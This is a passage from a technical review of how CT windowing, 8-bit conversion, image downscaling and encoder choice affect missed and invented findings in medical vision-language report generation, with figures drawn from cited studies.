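Emphysema, which destroys lung tissue and leaves more air, is 17 grey levels darker than healthy lung in the lung window. In the soft-tissue, brain and bone windows, both are black. A dense spot in spongy bone, which could be a tumour, is the same white as the bone around it in every narrow window except the bone window.

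A finding can also be faint without being lost. *BAT-RM* (2026), a paper on outlining cervical cancers for radiotherapy, describes tumours of 20 to 60 HU as invisible in a bone window. The formula gives them grey levels of about 63 to 70. A person might not notice such a small difference, but an encoder could in principle use it, whereas nothing can recover a difference between two values that have both become 0.

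Rounding doesn't always erase a difference completely. If noise scatters the pixel values by about 5 HU, white-matter pixels fall to the next lower grey level more often than grey-matter pixels do. Averaged over a large area, the two tissues would still differ by about a third of a grey level in the widest window, though that is very little for an encoder to work with.

Windows with the same name can have different limits. The mediastinal window, which shows the heart and large vessels, runs from −160 to 240 HU in *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) and from −120 to 180 HU in *Intensity-Spatial Dual Masked Autoencoder for Multi-Scale Feature Learning in Chest CT Segmentation* (2024). A blood vessel filled with contrast medium at 190 HU has a grey level of 223 in the first window and is pure white (255) in the second.

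### How public radiographs lost their grey levels

Radiographs have no fixed scale like Hounsfield units, because their pixel values depend on the machine and the exposure. They typically have 12 to 14 bits per pixel, so reducing them to 8 bits merges 16 to 64 neighbouring values into each grey level.

Johnson and colleagues made the JPEG version of MIMIC-CXR in four steps. They stretched each image so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 255, inverted it if necessary, redistributed the grey levels, and saved it as a JPEG with a quality setting of 95. (Their introduction mentions 12-bit images, but the method they describe produces 8-bit ones.)

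The stretching depends on the darkest and brightest pixels, which may not belong to the patient. Radiographs often carry bright letters that mark the side of the body, and Johnson and colleagues covered identifying text with black boxes. If a box has the value 0, a letter has the value 4,095, and the anatomy lies between 1,000 and 3,000, the anatomy gets only about 125 of the 256 grey levels.

Some DICOM files, marked with the tag MONOCHROME1, store bright areas as low numbers and must be inverted. Software that ignored the tag would produce a negative, with white lungs. Since fluid and pneumonia also make lungs whiter, this mistake could plausibly lead a model to report a finding that is not in the scan.

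The third step, histogram equalisation, gives each pixel a new grey level based on its rank:

new grey ≈ 255 × share of pixels that are equally dark or darker

Histogram equalisation spreads out common grey levels and squeezes rare ones together. If 20 neighbouring levels together contain only 0.4% of the pixels, they end up within about one level of each other, so a small, unusually bright object may lose its internal detail. Equalisation also cannot separate values that the earlier conversion to 8 bits merged.

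*Debiasing pipeline improves deep learning model generalization* (2022) found that two collections of chest radiographs were easy to tell apart by brightness and contrast, and that equalisation removed these differences. Without equalisation, a model could learn to recognise a hospital from the brightness of its images and expect the findings that are common there.

The code in *CheXpert Plus* (2024) that produces the Stanford collection's JPEGs divides by the highest value without first subtracting the lowest, so an image whose values run from 1,000 to 4,000 uses only about 192 grey levels before equalisation. Equalisation depends only on the order of the values, so it cancels most of this effect, but it cannot separate values that have already merged into one grey level.

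JPEG compression then discards some fine detail to save space. According to *ISLE*, MIMIC-CXR takes up 4.6 TB as DICOM files and 558 GB as JPEGs, about an eighth as much. Storing one byte per pixel instead of two halves the size, and compression reduces it by a further factor of about four. Neither paper measures whether compression changes what a model reports.

Most encoders take a colour picture as input, so the software copies the single grey image into the red, green and blue channels, which adds no information. The software then rescales the numbers. *MedGemma Technical Report* gives a range of −1 to 1. For other encoders, the software subtracts the average brightness of a collection of photographs and divides by the spread of brightness in that collection. Both calculations are reversible, so neither loses information that was still in the 8-bit picture. An encoder trained on photographs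 may still handle such pictures poorly.

### Three windows in one colour picture

Developers can put a different CT window in each colour channel. Google does this in MedGemma because the model's encoder was trained on only 256 values per channel.

| Window | MedGemma | MedGemma 1.5 | HU per grey level in MedGemma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung and bone | −1,225 to 1,025 HU | −1,024 to 1,024 HU (red) | 8.0 |
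| Soft tissue | −135 to 215 HU | −135 to 215 HU (green) | 1.4 |
| Brain | 0 to 80 HU | 0 to 80 HU (blue) | 0.31 |

*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives the colours and limits for the newer model. With these windows, white matter at 30 HU becomes a pixel with red 131, green 120 and blue 96, and grey matter at 35 HU becomes 132, 124 and 112. The difference that disappeared in the widest window is visible in the blue channel, and the lungs remain visible in the red one. The lungs still get only one grey level for every 8 HU, and all values above 1,024 HU look the same.

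MRI values have no physical scale, so MedGemma 1.5 stretches each MRI volume's values, from lowest to highest, across the 8-bit range and copies the result into all three channels. As with the radiographs, a single very bright spot can squeeze everything else into fewer levels. *Zero-shot evaluation* reduces this problem by cutting off the lowest and highest 0.5% of non-zero values.

These details are easy to miss. Google's documentation for MedSigLIP, the encoder used in MedGemma, says that its training included CT slices and that its input should range from −1 to 1, but doesn't mention CT windows. A developer who copied one grey window into all three channels would give the encoder a different kind of CT picture from those described in the MedGemma reports. Google Cloud offers software that lets MedGemma accept links to DICOM images. This software does the conversion, but the encoder still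 receives at most 256 values per channel.

Other developers keep the windows separate. *Zero-shot evaluation* sent the model one CT slice per request, as two pictures, one in a lung window and one in a mediastinal window, and named the windows in the prompt. For each finding, it used the highest probability from any slice in the scan. Using the highest probability can produce invented findings in a different way. If each of 48 slices had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 62% of healthy patients would have at least one. Neighbouring slices are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 2%.

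The model in *RadAgent* (2026) works more like a radiologist. It can call a tool that renders a chest CT in a lung, bone, abdomen or mediastinum window. Each picture is still only 8-bit, but the model can call the tool again for another one if it identifies the need.

General-purpose chat models usually receive ordinary pictures, so whoever prepares the upload chooses the window. In the MedGemma 1.5 tests, Google apparently gave Gemini 3 and the other comparison models the same colour-coded CT slices as MedGemma. On an internal set of head, chest and abdominal scans, the eight models scored between 52.8% and 62.9%, where guessing would give about 50%. The colour-coded slices preserve more of the CT values, but that evidently isn't enough to make a model accurate. The test doesn't show how much worse the models would have done with a single window.

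### Does the choice of window change the answers?

Minoccheri, Wittrup and colleagues (2026) compared one window with three in *Representation geometry shapes task performance in vision-language modeling for CT enterography*. The three windows covered −150 to 250, −1,000 to 1,000 and 0 to 500 HU. CT enterography is a scan of the bowel, used here for inflammatory bowel disease. They adapted BiomedCLIP to these scans and trained a simple classifier on its output to sort patients into normal, possibly abnormal and abnormal.

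| Slices supplied | One window | Three windows |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal only | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| Horizontal, front-to-back and side-to-side planes | 49.0% | 47.4% |

*Accuracy on the test set.*

Minoccheri and colleagues conclude that contrast within each slice matters more than covering more of the body. However, using three windows improved results by 3.0 points with horizontal slices alone and worsened them by 1.6 points when the model also received the other planes. With 125 test patients, these differences amount to about four and two patients, so both could easily be chance.

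The paper is also inconsistent about its best result, 56.8%, which comes from horizontal slices alone in one table and from all three planes in another. That figure is exactly 71 of 125 patients, but no whole number of patients gives any of the other three percentages. Those may be averages over several runs, in which case they aren't directly comparable with the 56.8%. Three programs extracted the labels from the reports, and their labels all matched for only 28% of the test patients.

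The same researchers trained MedGemma to write report summaries, where invented findings could have appeared. They used only one soft-tissue window, so they didn't test the effect of the window on those summaries.

To check a method for selecting chest CT slices, *XGLASS* (2026) gave the medical models MedGemma and Lingshu slices in two forms, with three windows in the colour channels or with one wide window copied into all three. The method improved F1 with both forms, but we can't tell from an F1 score whether either form led to more invented findings.

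Some evidence that the window matters comes from outside vision-language models. *Random Window Augmentations for Deep Learning Robustness* (2025) found that a narrow window chosen for the task helped networks outline liver tumours. Those networks mark pixels and don't write text, so they have no language prior to rely on.

### From a lost difference to an invented finding

The evidence that 8-bit conversion causes invented findings is indirect, because none of these experiments counted them separately. The arithmetic proves only that some differences in the scan are missing from the picture, and what a model writes in their place depends on its prior.

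Suppose software saves every chest CT in a soft-tissue window, which turns both healthy lung and emphysema black. Unless the scan shows other signs of emphysema, the likelihood ratio for it is close to 1, so its probability stays near the prior. A model with a 10% prior would leave emphysema out of every report and miss every case, while one with a 60% prior would report it for every patient, including those with healthy lungs. A better model would write that this window doesn't show the lungs well enough to tell.

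Training can make the problem worse if the radiologists viewed the full range of values, just as it does when software shrinks the image and a small pneumothorax disappears.

To test this directly, researchers could give one model the same scans in two windows, one that shows a finding and one that hides it, and keep the prompt unchanged. They would then count missed and invented findings separately. The conversion would be causing omissions if the model stopped reporting the finding when it was hidden, and hallucinations if the model began reporting it in healthy patients.

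## Does shrinking the image cause missed and invented findings?

Before a vision encoder receives a radiograph, software usually shrinks it to a fraction of its original width. Suppose a radiograph is 2,500 pixels wide and each pixel covers 0.14 mm, so the whole image covers 350 mm. A lung nodule 6 mm across, which could be an early cancer, is then 6 ÷ 0.14 = 43 pixels wide. If the software shrinks the image to a width of N pixels, the nodule's width becomes

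43 × N ÷ 2,500

| Image width in pixels | Width of one pixel | 6 mm nodule | 1 mm line | Patches of 14 × 14 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.14 mm | 43 pixels | 7 pixels | about 32,000 |
| 896 | 0.39 mm | 15 pixels | 2.6 pixels | 4,096 |
| 518 | 0.68 mm | 9 pixels | 1.5 pixels | 1,369 |
| 224 | 1.56 mm | 4 pixels | 0.6 pixels | 256 |

*Patch counts assume a square image.*

Shrinking normally averages neighbouring pixels. At a width of 224 pixels, each new pixel is the average of about 125 old ones. If a line 1 mm thick is 10 grey levels brighter than its surroundings, it ends up about 6 levels brighter and one pixel wide. A large, faint shadow keeps its full difference in brightness, and averaging also removes some of the random noise around it. A big pleural effusion can therefore stay as visible as before while the thin edge of a collapsed lung almost disappears.

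Fine detail also helps to tell findings from harmless look-alikes. A blood vessel that points towards the viewer looks like a small round spot, and a fold of skin can look like the edge of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Suppose that, out of 1,000 patients, 20 have a nodule and 100 have a vessel that looks the same once the image is shrunk. Only 17% of these spots are nodules, so a model that reports a finding only when it is more likely than not misses all 20. Now suppose that, on a hospital ward, 60 patients have a pneumothorax and 40 have a skin fold that looks the same in the shrunken image. The model reports 100 pneumothoraces, 40 of them invented. In these made-up examples, losing detail causes missed findings when the finding is rarer than its look-alike and invented findings when it is more common.

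### Why models don't take the full-size image

A full-size radiograph would give about 32,000 visual tokens, compared with 1,369 for one shrunk to 518 pixels wide. The language model compares each token with the ones before it, so ten times as many tokens need about a hundred times as many comparisons. Developers therefore set a token budget, which limits how many visual tokens the language model receives. Many encoders also expect images of one fixed size.

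Software can get around the fixed size by cutting a large image into tiles, which the encoder processes separately. *Seeing What Matters* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how InternVL-1.5, a general-purpose model, uses tiles of 448 × 448 pixels together with a small copy of the whole image. A square radiograph 2,500 pixels wide would need 36 tiles. Tiling keeps the detail but produces many more tokens, most of which describe parts of the chest where nothing is wrong.

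Token merging reduces the number of tokens after the encoder has processed the image. The simplest method, pooling, averages the lists of numbers for neighbouring patches. Pixel shuffle joins those lists end to end, which gives fewer but longer lists. A Perceiver uses a fixed number of learned queries that each collect information from all the tokens. *Argus* (2024), a study of CT report models, used pooling and pixel shuffle to cut 2,048 tokens to 256. It says pooling can lose spatial detail and squeezing a scan into 64 Perceiver queries loses a lot of information, while pixel shuffle discards nothing.

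Because patches are merged, the size of the input image can be a misleading measure of how much detail reaches the language model. MedGemma divides an 896-pixel-wide image into 4,096 patches but passes only 256 tokens to the language model. Each token covers a square of the chest about 22 mm wide, the same as in a 224-pixel image with one token per patch. The encoder receives a sharper image but has to fit what it detects into the same number of tokens.

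### Which findings depend on resolution?

The clearest evidence on how image size affects each type of finding comes from classifiers, which output a probability for each finding rather than text. In *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance*, Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network at five image sizes on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal radiographs. They measured AUC, the probability that the network scores a patient with the finding above one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

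| Finding | 64 pixels | 256 pixels | 512 pixels | 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 66.9% | 76.1% | 78.0% | 80.3% |
| Pleural thickening | 73.0% | 75.7% | 76.3% | 79.6% |
| Emphysema | 82.4% | 90.0% | 91.3% | 93.7% |
| Pneumothorax | 79.9% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 87.7% |
| Pleural effusion | 84.5% | 87.7% | 87.4% | 87.9% |
| Enlarged heart | 85.8% | 90.6% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Mean of all 14 findings | 77.5% | 82.7% | 82.6% | 84.2% |

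Going from 256 to 1,024 pixels raised the mean by only 1.5 points, but the figure for nodules rose by 4.2, while the figures for effusions and enlarged hearts barely changed. The figure for emphysema rose by 3.7, although emphysema can affect most of the lung. The benefit seems to depend on how fine the visible signs are, and a large finding can have fine signs. The mean didn't improve between 256 and 512 pixels, which fits an older study by Sabottke and Spieler, who got their best results between 256 and 448 pixels but tested nothing above 600.

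Wollek and colleagues also made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced each output. They drew boxes around the hottest areas and compared them with boxes that came with the dataset. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the dataset's box was at least 10% of the total area the two covered. The networks located none of the 18 marked nodules at 256 pixels and below, 5 at 512 pixels and 11 at 1,024.

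Part of this comes from the test itself, because a small input image gives a coarse heat map. In this type of network, one cell of the map normally covers 32 × 32 input pixels. At an image size of 128 pixels, a cell is about 12 times as large as the average nodule's box, so the network could hardly pass. The failure at 256 pixels is more informative, because a cell is then only three times as large as the box.

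The 256-pixel network still distinguished patients with nodules from those without fairly well, with an AUC of 76.1%. Wollek and colleagues conclude that low resolution forces a network to rely on misleading features that accompany the finding in the training data. This leads to both false alarms and missed findings, but the researchers did not count either.

*Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* found a similar pattern in RAD-DINO, MAIRA-2's encoder. It trained the encoder on images at several sizes between 224 and 518 pixels and tested each version with linear probes. The probes got worse at detecting pneumothorax and chest tubes as the images got smaller, but resolution made little difference to conspicuous findings such as an enlarged heart. *Boosting Medical Visual Understanding From Multi-Granular Language Learning* (2025) also found that 512-pixel images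 gave better results than 128- or 64-pixel images on every measure for portable chest X-rays.

These experiments show that shrinking the image removes information about some findings before any language model is involved. The probes' scores combine missed findings with false alarms, so they can't show which increased.

### Sharper patches for chest X-ray reports

Two studies from 2026 tested how image resolution affects models that write reports. Li and colleagues compared two versions of a model, one given the whole radiograph at 384 pixels and the other at 1,024. They then built LePaX, which processes selected parts of the image in more detail.

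LePaX starts with a small version of the radiograph. A small network predicts which areas would benefit most from more detail, and the software cuts five patches of 384 × 384 pixels from those areas in a larger version of the image. The encoder processes each patch, and a fusion step adds the new detail to the matching places in its description of the whole image. The language model then receives 128 tokens, as many as it would without the patches. The selecting network learns from a disease classifier's heat maps as well as from the ordinary training on reports.

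| Version | BLEU-4 | RadGraph-F1 | Visual tokens | Time per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image at 384 pixels | 0.237 | 0.319 | 128 | 2.3 s |
| Whole image at 1,024 pixels | 0.240 | 0.320 | 1,280 | 10.0 s |
| LePaX, patches from 1,024 pixels | 0.245 | 0.331 | 128 | 2.4 s |
| LePaX, patches from 1,920 pixels | 0.253 | 0.346 | 128 | 2.7 s |

Enlarging the whole image used ten times as many tokens but barely changed the scores. The selected patches helped more, especially when they came from the larger image, although five of those patches cover at most a fifth of it.

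But the scores don't prove that LePaX found more small lesions. Patches from random places raised BLEU-4 from 0.237 to 0.243, more than a third of the full improvement, even though random patches would usually miss a particular nodule. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra processing in the fusion step. Giving the language model the selected patches as about 640 separate tokens, without fusion, lowered BLEU-4 slightly to 0.235. So extra detail can be useless, or even harmful, if the model receives it in a form it can't use well.

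The comparison also doesn't separate missed findings from invented ones. Li and colleagues report that 59.5% of the findings in LePaX's output were in the reference reports, and that the output included 47.9% of the findings in those reports. They don't give these figures for the versions at other resolutions.

Two printed examples illustrate what changed. In one, the radiologist described a large collection of fluid and air around the right lung. The 384-pixel model reported the fluid but wrote that there was no pneumothorax (air around the lung), while LePaX reported both. In the other, the 384-pixel model described a partial collapse at the base of the right lung that the radiologist hadn't mentioned. LePaX correctly omitted the collapse but called the heart normal, although the radiologist had described it as mildly enlarged. Both LePaX reports also say that findings are unchanged since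 an earlier examination, which the current image can't show at any level of detail.

### CT scans with a fixed number of tokens

Resolution is a bigger problem in CT because a scan can have hundreds of slices. The encoder Curia, for example, divides a 512 × 512 pixel slice into 1,024 patches, so a scan with 192 slices has almost 200,000 patches.

Suprijadi, Stock and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution Meets Reduction*, ran what they believe is the first controlled study of resolution in CT report writing. They used two collections (CT-RATE for the chest and Merlin for the abdomen), two encoders (Primus and Curia) and five projectors that reduce the number of tokens. The language model always received 1,728 tokens with Primus and 2,048 with Curia. They trained each combination three times and measured macro-F1 for 18 chest findings and 30 abdominal findings.

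One study compared three ways to prepare a scan: resizing the whole scan, cropping it to the relevant anatomy first, or cropping it and also keeping more detail. Cropping improved the score in 19 of 20 combinations, by an average of 3.7 points for Primus and 1.1 for Curia. Cropping removes empty space and irrelevant anatomy, so more of the pixels and tokens represent the relevant organs.

Keeping still more detail lowered the score by an average of 1.2 points on chest scans and 1.1 on abdominal ones, but results varied widely. On abdominal scans, one projector lost 9.2 points with Primus, while another gained 4.6 with Curia. Without the 9.2-point loss, the average change for the abdomen would be close to zero.

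| Projector | Chest, Primus | Chest, Curia | Abdomen, Primus | Abdomen, Curia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AveragePool (averages neighbouring tokens) | −2.4 | 0 | −1.4 | 0 |
| ConcatAdapter (joins neighbouring tokens) | −3.5 | −1.1 | −9.2 | −1.7 |
| AttentionPool (one layer of learned queries) | −2.6 | −2.1 | −5.5 | −0.2 |
| TokenPacker (local summaries) | −1.3 | +0.2 | +2.3 | +2.4 |
| PerceiverResampler (several layers of learned queries) | −0.3 | +1.1 | −2.5 | +4.6 |

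*Change in macro-F1, in points, when a cropped scan keeps more detail. AveragePool with Curia gives identical results either way.*

The ConcatAdapter, which works like pixel shuffle, did worst even though it discards nothing when it joins the tokens. The joined tokens are so long that the next layer needs far more parameters, which makes that layer harder to train.

This experiment tests how best to use a fixed budget, so it doesn't show that extra detail is worthless. The more detailed scans had to be compressed 32-fold, compared with 8-fold for the cropped Primus scans and 4-fold for the Curia scans. With Curia, the encoder received the same 192 slices in both cases, and the difference was whether the software then averaged the encoder's output over groups of 24 slices or groups of 3. If the scan covers 480 mm of the body, a 6 mm gallstone appears in about two or three slices, so averaging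 over 24 heavily dilutes its signal.

Higher resolution did seem to help with small findings. Suprijadi and colleagues report clear gains for gallstones and kidney cysts, and show a scan where the higher-resolution model found a small gallstone and a cyst that the other missed. But the two models also had different projectors, so resolution may not explain all of the improvement.

### One token instead of 1,369

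Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, in *Do Clinical VLMs Need Dense Visual Tokens?*, tested how much of the encoder's output a chest X-ray model uses. They built their own version of LLaVA-Rad, a report-writing model, and changed the visual tokens before the projector. The report scores stayed about the same when they averaged all 1,369 tokens into one, and nearly the same when they averaged only 14 random tokens, about 1% of the total. Removing the tokens for particular regions lowered the scores modestly, with the largest drop in the CheXbert scores for findings.

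If a nodule lies within one patch, 14 randomly chosen tokens have a 1% chance of including it. The researchers conclude that the model uses the image mainly as a rough overall signal and relies little on exact locations.

The experiment reduced the number of tokens but left the image resolution unchanged, so it doesn't show that a blurred image would have done just as well. The encoder had processed all the patches together before the tokens were averaged, and each token can contain information about the rest of the image as well as its own patch. An averaged token may still carry a sign of the nodule that the encoder could detect only in a sharp image.

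The result also doesn't hold for every kind of scan. When Suprijadi and colleagues increased the compression of cropped Primus scans from 8 to 64 times by averaging more neighbouring tokens, macro-F1 fell by 2.3 points for the chest and 7.8 for the abdomen. *Enhancing Fine-Grained Spatial Grounding in 3D CT Report Generation via Discriminative Guidance* (2026) compared a chest CT model with a version that received only text cues about the findings. Adding visual tokens consistently improved the model's placement of nodules, consolidation and hazy areas in the correct lobe of the lung. This suggests that at least some models use their visual tokens for more than an overall impression.

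### Why more detail often leaves the scores unchanged

The studies of classifiers and encoders show that small images lose information, yet sharper images often barely improve report scores. The simplest explanation is that most findings in the test reports are large, so improvements on the few small ones barely change an average over 14 or 30 findings. In the CT study, each of the 30 abdominal findings counts for one thirtieth of the macro-F1. A 15-point gain for gallstones would therefore raise the total by only half a point, which is less than the difference often seen between repeated training runs of the same model.

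Scores based on wording are likely to be even less sensitive, because a missed nodule may change only one sentence in a report. Parikh and colleagues found that reports can score well even when clinical terms are missing. Ruffini (2026), in *SHOVIR*, found that the models with the best report scores aren't necessarily the best at linking their statements to the right part of the image.

It is also possible that the detail reaches the language model but doesn't affect what it writes. The chest CT experiment by Maye-Lasserre and colleagues suggests this, because better encoders helped a classifier but not the reports. The LLaVA-Rad test does too, although coarse scores could also explain that result.

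Researchers could separate these explanations by training two copies of a model on the same reports. One copy would receive radiographs at 518 pixels. The other would receive them shrunk to 224 pixels and enlarged back to 518, so both would use 1,369 tokens per image and only the detail would differ. The test images would need findings that radiologists had marked and measured.

| Result with sharp images | Likely explanation |
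|---|---|
| Reports include more small findings, but the overall score stays the same | The score is too coarse |
| Linear probes on the tokens detect more small findings, but the reports don't include more | The language model doesn't use the detail |
| Neither the probes nor the reports improve | The encoder doesn't capture the detail |

Training both copies matters because if the researchers blurred the images only during testing, the model might make mistakes simply from never having trained on blurred images.

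### Does low resolution lead to invented findings?

No study found so far has varied the resolution of the images given to a vision-language model and counted the findings it invents. Wang and Li counted invented and missed findings separately, but they compared models, not image sizes. RAD-DINO's developers suggest that the ambiguity of small images may have led earlier report-writing models to hallucinate, but they did not test this.

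Wollek and colleagues come closest to counting false positives. They calculated what share of the boxes drawn from each heat map matched the marked finding. For nodules, this share averaged 0% at sizes up to 256 pixels, 15.0% at 512 and 32.6% at 1,024. For enlarged hearts, it fell from 94.6% at 256 pixels to 24.2% at 1,024 because the sharper maps highlighted only parts of the heart. Every patient in this test had the finding in question, so an extra box means that the map highlighted the wrong place. The test does not measure how often the network would report a nodule in a healthy patient.

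The evidence for missed findings is better, though still indirect. Nodules, pneumothoraces and chest tubes are harder for a classifier to detect in small images, and a report-writing model can't reliably describe what its encoder no longer detects. Nodules are uncommon in most report collections, so the language prior makes omission the more likely error. Tubes and lines are common in intensive care, where a model might instead describe one it can't detect. In one example from the LePaX study, the 384-pixel model wrote only that the devices were "in standard position", while LePaX named the breathing tube and gave its distance from the point where the windpipe divides.

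A model trained on reports that describe details lost in resizing could invent findings more often, as in the earlier example of the small pneumothorax. Suprijadi and colleagues warn of a similar risk when a chest CT is cropped to the lungs, because the training reports still describe the anatomy that was removed, which may encourage a model to write about structures missing from its input. Their macro-F1 covers only findings in the lungs, heart and blood vessels, so it wouldn't reveal an invented finding in the liver.

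## Do encoders trained on photographs see less in a scan?

A sharp image is useful only if the encoder keeps its details, and many encoders learned from photographs which details to keep. Colour and outline are usually enough to recognise a dog, wherever it stands in the picture. Chest radiographs have no colour, show the ribs, heart and lungs overlapping, and have nearly the same layout for every patient. An abnormality may be a slight whitening, a fine change in texture, or an ordinary object in the wrong place, such as a feeding tube that ends in the lung. Training on photographs rarely requires an encoder to represent these features precisely.

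Some training methods also teach an encoder to ignore differences between images. The DINO methods, for example, blur some of the image copies they compare. Because the encoder must produce similar numbers for a blurred copy and a sharp one, it learns to disregard whatever the blurring removed. This does little harm with photographs of dogs, but it could make the encoder miss the fine lines of lung fibrosis. RAD-DINO's training therefore used larger crops and milder blurring for radiographs, as *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* explains.

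Training on radiographs paired with reports avoids the mismatch with photographs, but reports omit details. Many MIMIC-CXR reports on healthy patients contain the phrase "No cardiopulmonary process". Contrastive training pulls these patients' images towards nearly the same text, so it does little to make the encoder represent how the patients differ. One report also covers both the frontal and the side view, so training pairs the side view with findings that only the frontal view shows clearly.

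RAD-DINO's developers tested whether text-trained encoders lose information that reports rarely mention. They took about 60,000 MIMIC-CXR images with no reported findings and trained linear probes to predict that information.

| Encoder | Trained on | Sex | Age group | Body mass index group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioViL-T | Radiographs and reports | 75.1% | 60.8% | 47.6% |
| BiomedCLIP | Figures and captions from papers | 86.0% | 56.5% | 54.2% |
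| RAD-DINO | Radiographs only | 99.6% | 72.3% | 71.3% |

*Accuracy. Age and body mass index each had five groups.*

The encoders also differ in image size and training data, but the developers expect these differences to matter less here because sex and weight affect the whole image.

### Changing only the encoder

The same paper tests how much the encoder matters for reports. The developers built vision-language models that differed only in their encoder. All of them used the same type of projector, the same language model (Vicuna-7B) and the same 146,909 training pairs from MIMIC-CXR. The developers did not update the encoder while training the rest of each model. Each model received one frontal radiograph and a short instruction, with no patient history or earlier report. The table gives results on 2,461 test images.

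| Encoder | Trained on | Image size in pixels | Visual tokens | ROUGE-L | Macro-F1, 14 findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Photographs | 518 | 1,369 | 22.7 | 18.6% |
| CLIP | Web images and captions | 224 | 256 | 23.0 | 24.7% |
| BiomedCLIP | Figures and captions from papers | 224 | 256 | 23.1 | 24.9% |
| CLIP | Web images and captions | 336 | 576 | 23.3 | 25.3% |
| CheXzero | Radiographs and reports | 224 | 49 | 23.2 | 26.2% |
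| BioViL-T | Radiographs and reports | 512 | 196 | 23.5 | 28.4% |
| RAD-DINO | Radiographs | 518 | 1,369 | 24.6 | 31.9% |

Macro-F1 rises by 72% from the worst encoder to the best, while ROUGE-L rises by only 8%. The difference is even larger on IU X-ray, a dataset that neither the encoders nor the language model had been trained on. Macro-F1 there was 12.3% with DINOv2 and 25.5% with RAD-DINO, while ROUGE-L was 25.4 and 25.8.

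A model with a weak encoder writes reports that match radiologists' wording about as closely as those from a model with a strong encoder, but its findings are much less accurate. We would expect this if the language model learns the wording from reports and depends on the encoder for the findings. A doctor who read only the drafts would see little sign that one model was worse.

BiomedCLIP scored about the same as the general-purpose CLIP on MIMIC-CXR and much lower on IU X-ray (7.1% versus 18.1%). Training on medical images evidently doesn't guarantee a better encoder, at least when their captions are as incomplete as those in scientific papers.

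### Image size, amount of data or method?

DINOv2 had the largest images and the most tokens, yet its reports had the lowest macro-F1. RAD-DINO had the same image size and number of tokens but scored 13.3 points higher, so neither can explain the gap. Network size can't explain it either, because the DINOv2 encoder in this test has 1.1 billion parameters and RAD-DINO has 87 million. The most obvious remaining difference is that RAD-DINO was trained on 838,000 radiographs.

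Training on more radiographs helped only slightly. The developers also trained a control version on only 197,000 MIMIC-CXR images, and it reached 31.5%. The other 640,000 or so images added 0.4 points on MIMIC-CXR and 1.7 on IU X-ray. The control had an advantage on MIMIC-CXR because its training and test images came from the same hospital.

BioViL-T, which was trained on the same collection with reports, reached 28.4% at almost the same image size. The 95% confidence intervals for BioViL-T and the control don't overlap, so the training method may well matter in addition to the data. But BioViL-T is also a smaller network of a different type and passes on only 196 tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reports.

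Both versions of RAD-DINO started from a DINOv2 encoder already trained on photographs, and the developers found that this helped. The results therefore support training such an encoder further on radiographs rather than excluding photographs.

### A photograph-trained encoder that does well

Khan, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *RadJEPA*, repeated the comparison with newer encoders. RadJEPA adapts a method called I-JEPA, which trains a network to predict the encoder's description of hidden parts of an image from a visible part. It uses no text and doesn't train the network to match blurred or recoloured copies of an image. Khan and colleagues trained RadJEPA from scratch on 839,364 public radiographs.

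With Vicuna-7B and the same MIMIC-CXR data, RadJEPA reached a macro-F1 of 32.6%, compared with 32.0% for RAD-DINO. The confidence intervals overlap, and they account for the choice of test patients but not for variation between training runs. A RadJEPA control trained only on MIMIC-CXR reached 31.9%. RadJEPA reached its 32.6% with smaller, 224-pixel images, which suggests that a suitable encoder can make up for a smaller image on this average score.

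More surprisingly, the original I-JEPA, which learned from 1.28 million photographs and no medical images, reached 29.4%. It beat BiomedCLIP (24.9%) and CheXzero (26.2%), and its lead over BioViL-T (28.4%) was within the margin of error.

Khan and colleagues then put the encoders into four other vision-language models, again training the projector and the language model on MIMIC-CXR.

| Model | DINOv2 | I-JEPA | RAD-DINO | RadJEPA |
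|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLLaVA | 14.7% | 27.4% | 29.2% | 29.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 16.8% | 29.8% | 31.3% | 32.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 15.3% | 24.7% | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| Phi-4 | 13.9% | 27.9% | 29.5% | 29.3% |

*Macro-F1 for 14 findings on MIMIC-CXR.*

I-JEPA is only 1.5 to 1.8 points behind RAD-DINO in three of the four models, while DINOv2 is about 15 points behind in all four. I-JEPA and DINOv2 both learned from photographs without text, so that training alone can't explain most of DINOv2's deficit. The paper gives conflicting image sizes and token counts for I-JEPA, so it is hard to rule out an effect of resolution.

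### What do the encoders detect?

Both papers also ran linear probes on VinDr-CXR, a set of chest X-rays labelled by radiologists, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct, averaged over all the thresholds at which it could report the finding. Random guessing gives a score about equal to the share of patients who have the finding.

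| Encoder | Trained on | Linear probe, six findings | Macro-F1 of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 224 pixels | Web images and captions | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| BioViL-T | Radiographs and reports | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| BiomedCLIP | Figures and captions from papers | 35.9% | 24.9% |
| CheXzero | Radiographs and reports | 41.1% | 26.2% |
| DINOv2 | Photographs | 45.6% | 18.6% |
| I-JEPA | Photographs | 47.0% | 29.4% |
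| RAD-DINO | Photographs, then radiographs | 49.8% | 32.0% |
| RadJEPA | Radiographs | 55.2% | 32.6% |

*Probe scores are averages over the six findings that both papers tested. Reports are for MIMIC-CXR.*

The probes detected these findings much better from DINOv2's output than from CLIP's or BiomedCLIP's, even though DINOv2's reports were the least accurate. The probes did only about 4 points worse with DINOv2's output than with RAD-DINO's. Encoders trained on photographs appear to capture somewhat less about these findings than encoders trained on radiographs, but the difference is far smaller than the gap in report accuracy suggests.

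The probes in the two papers may have been trained on different numbers of images, since one paper reports 1,500 and the other 15,000. The difference probably matters little, because RAD-DINO's average was almost the same in both (50.5% and 49.8%).

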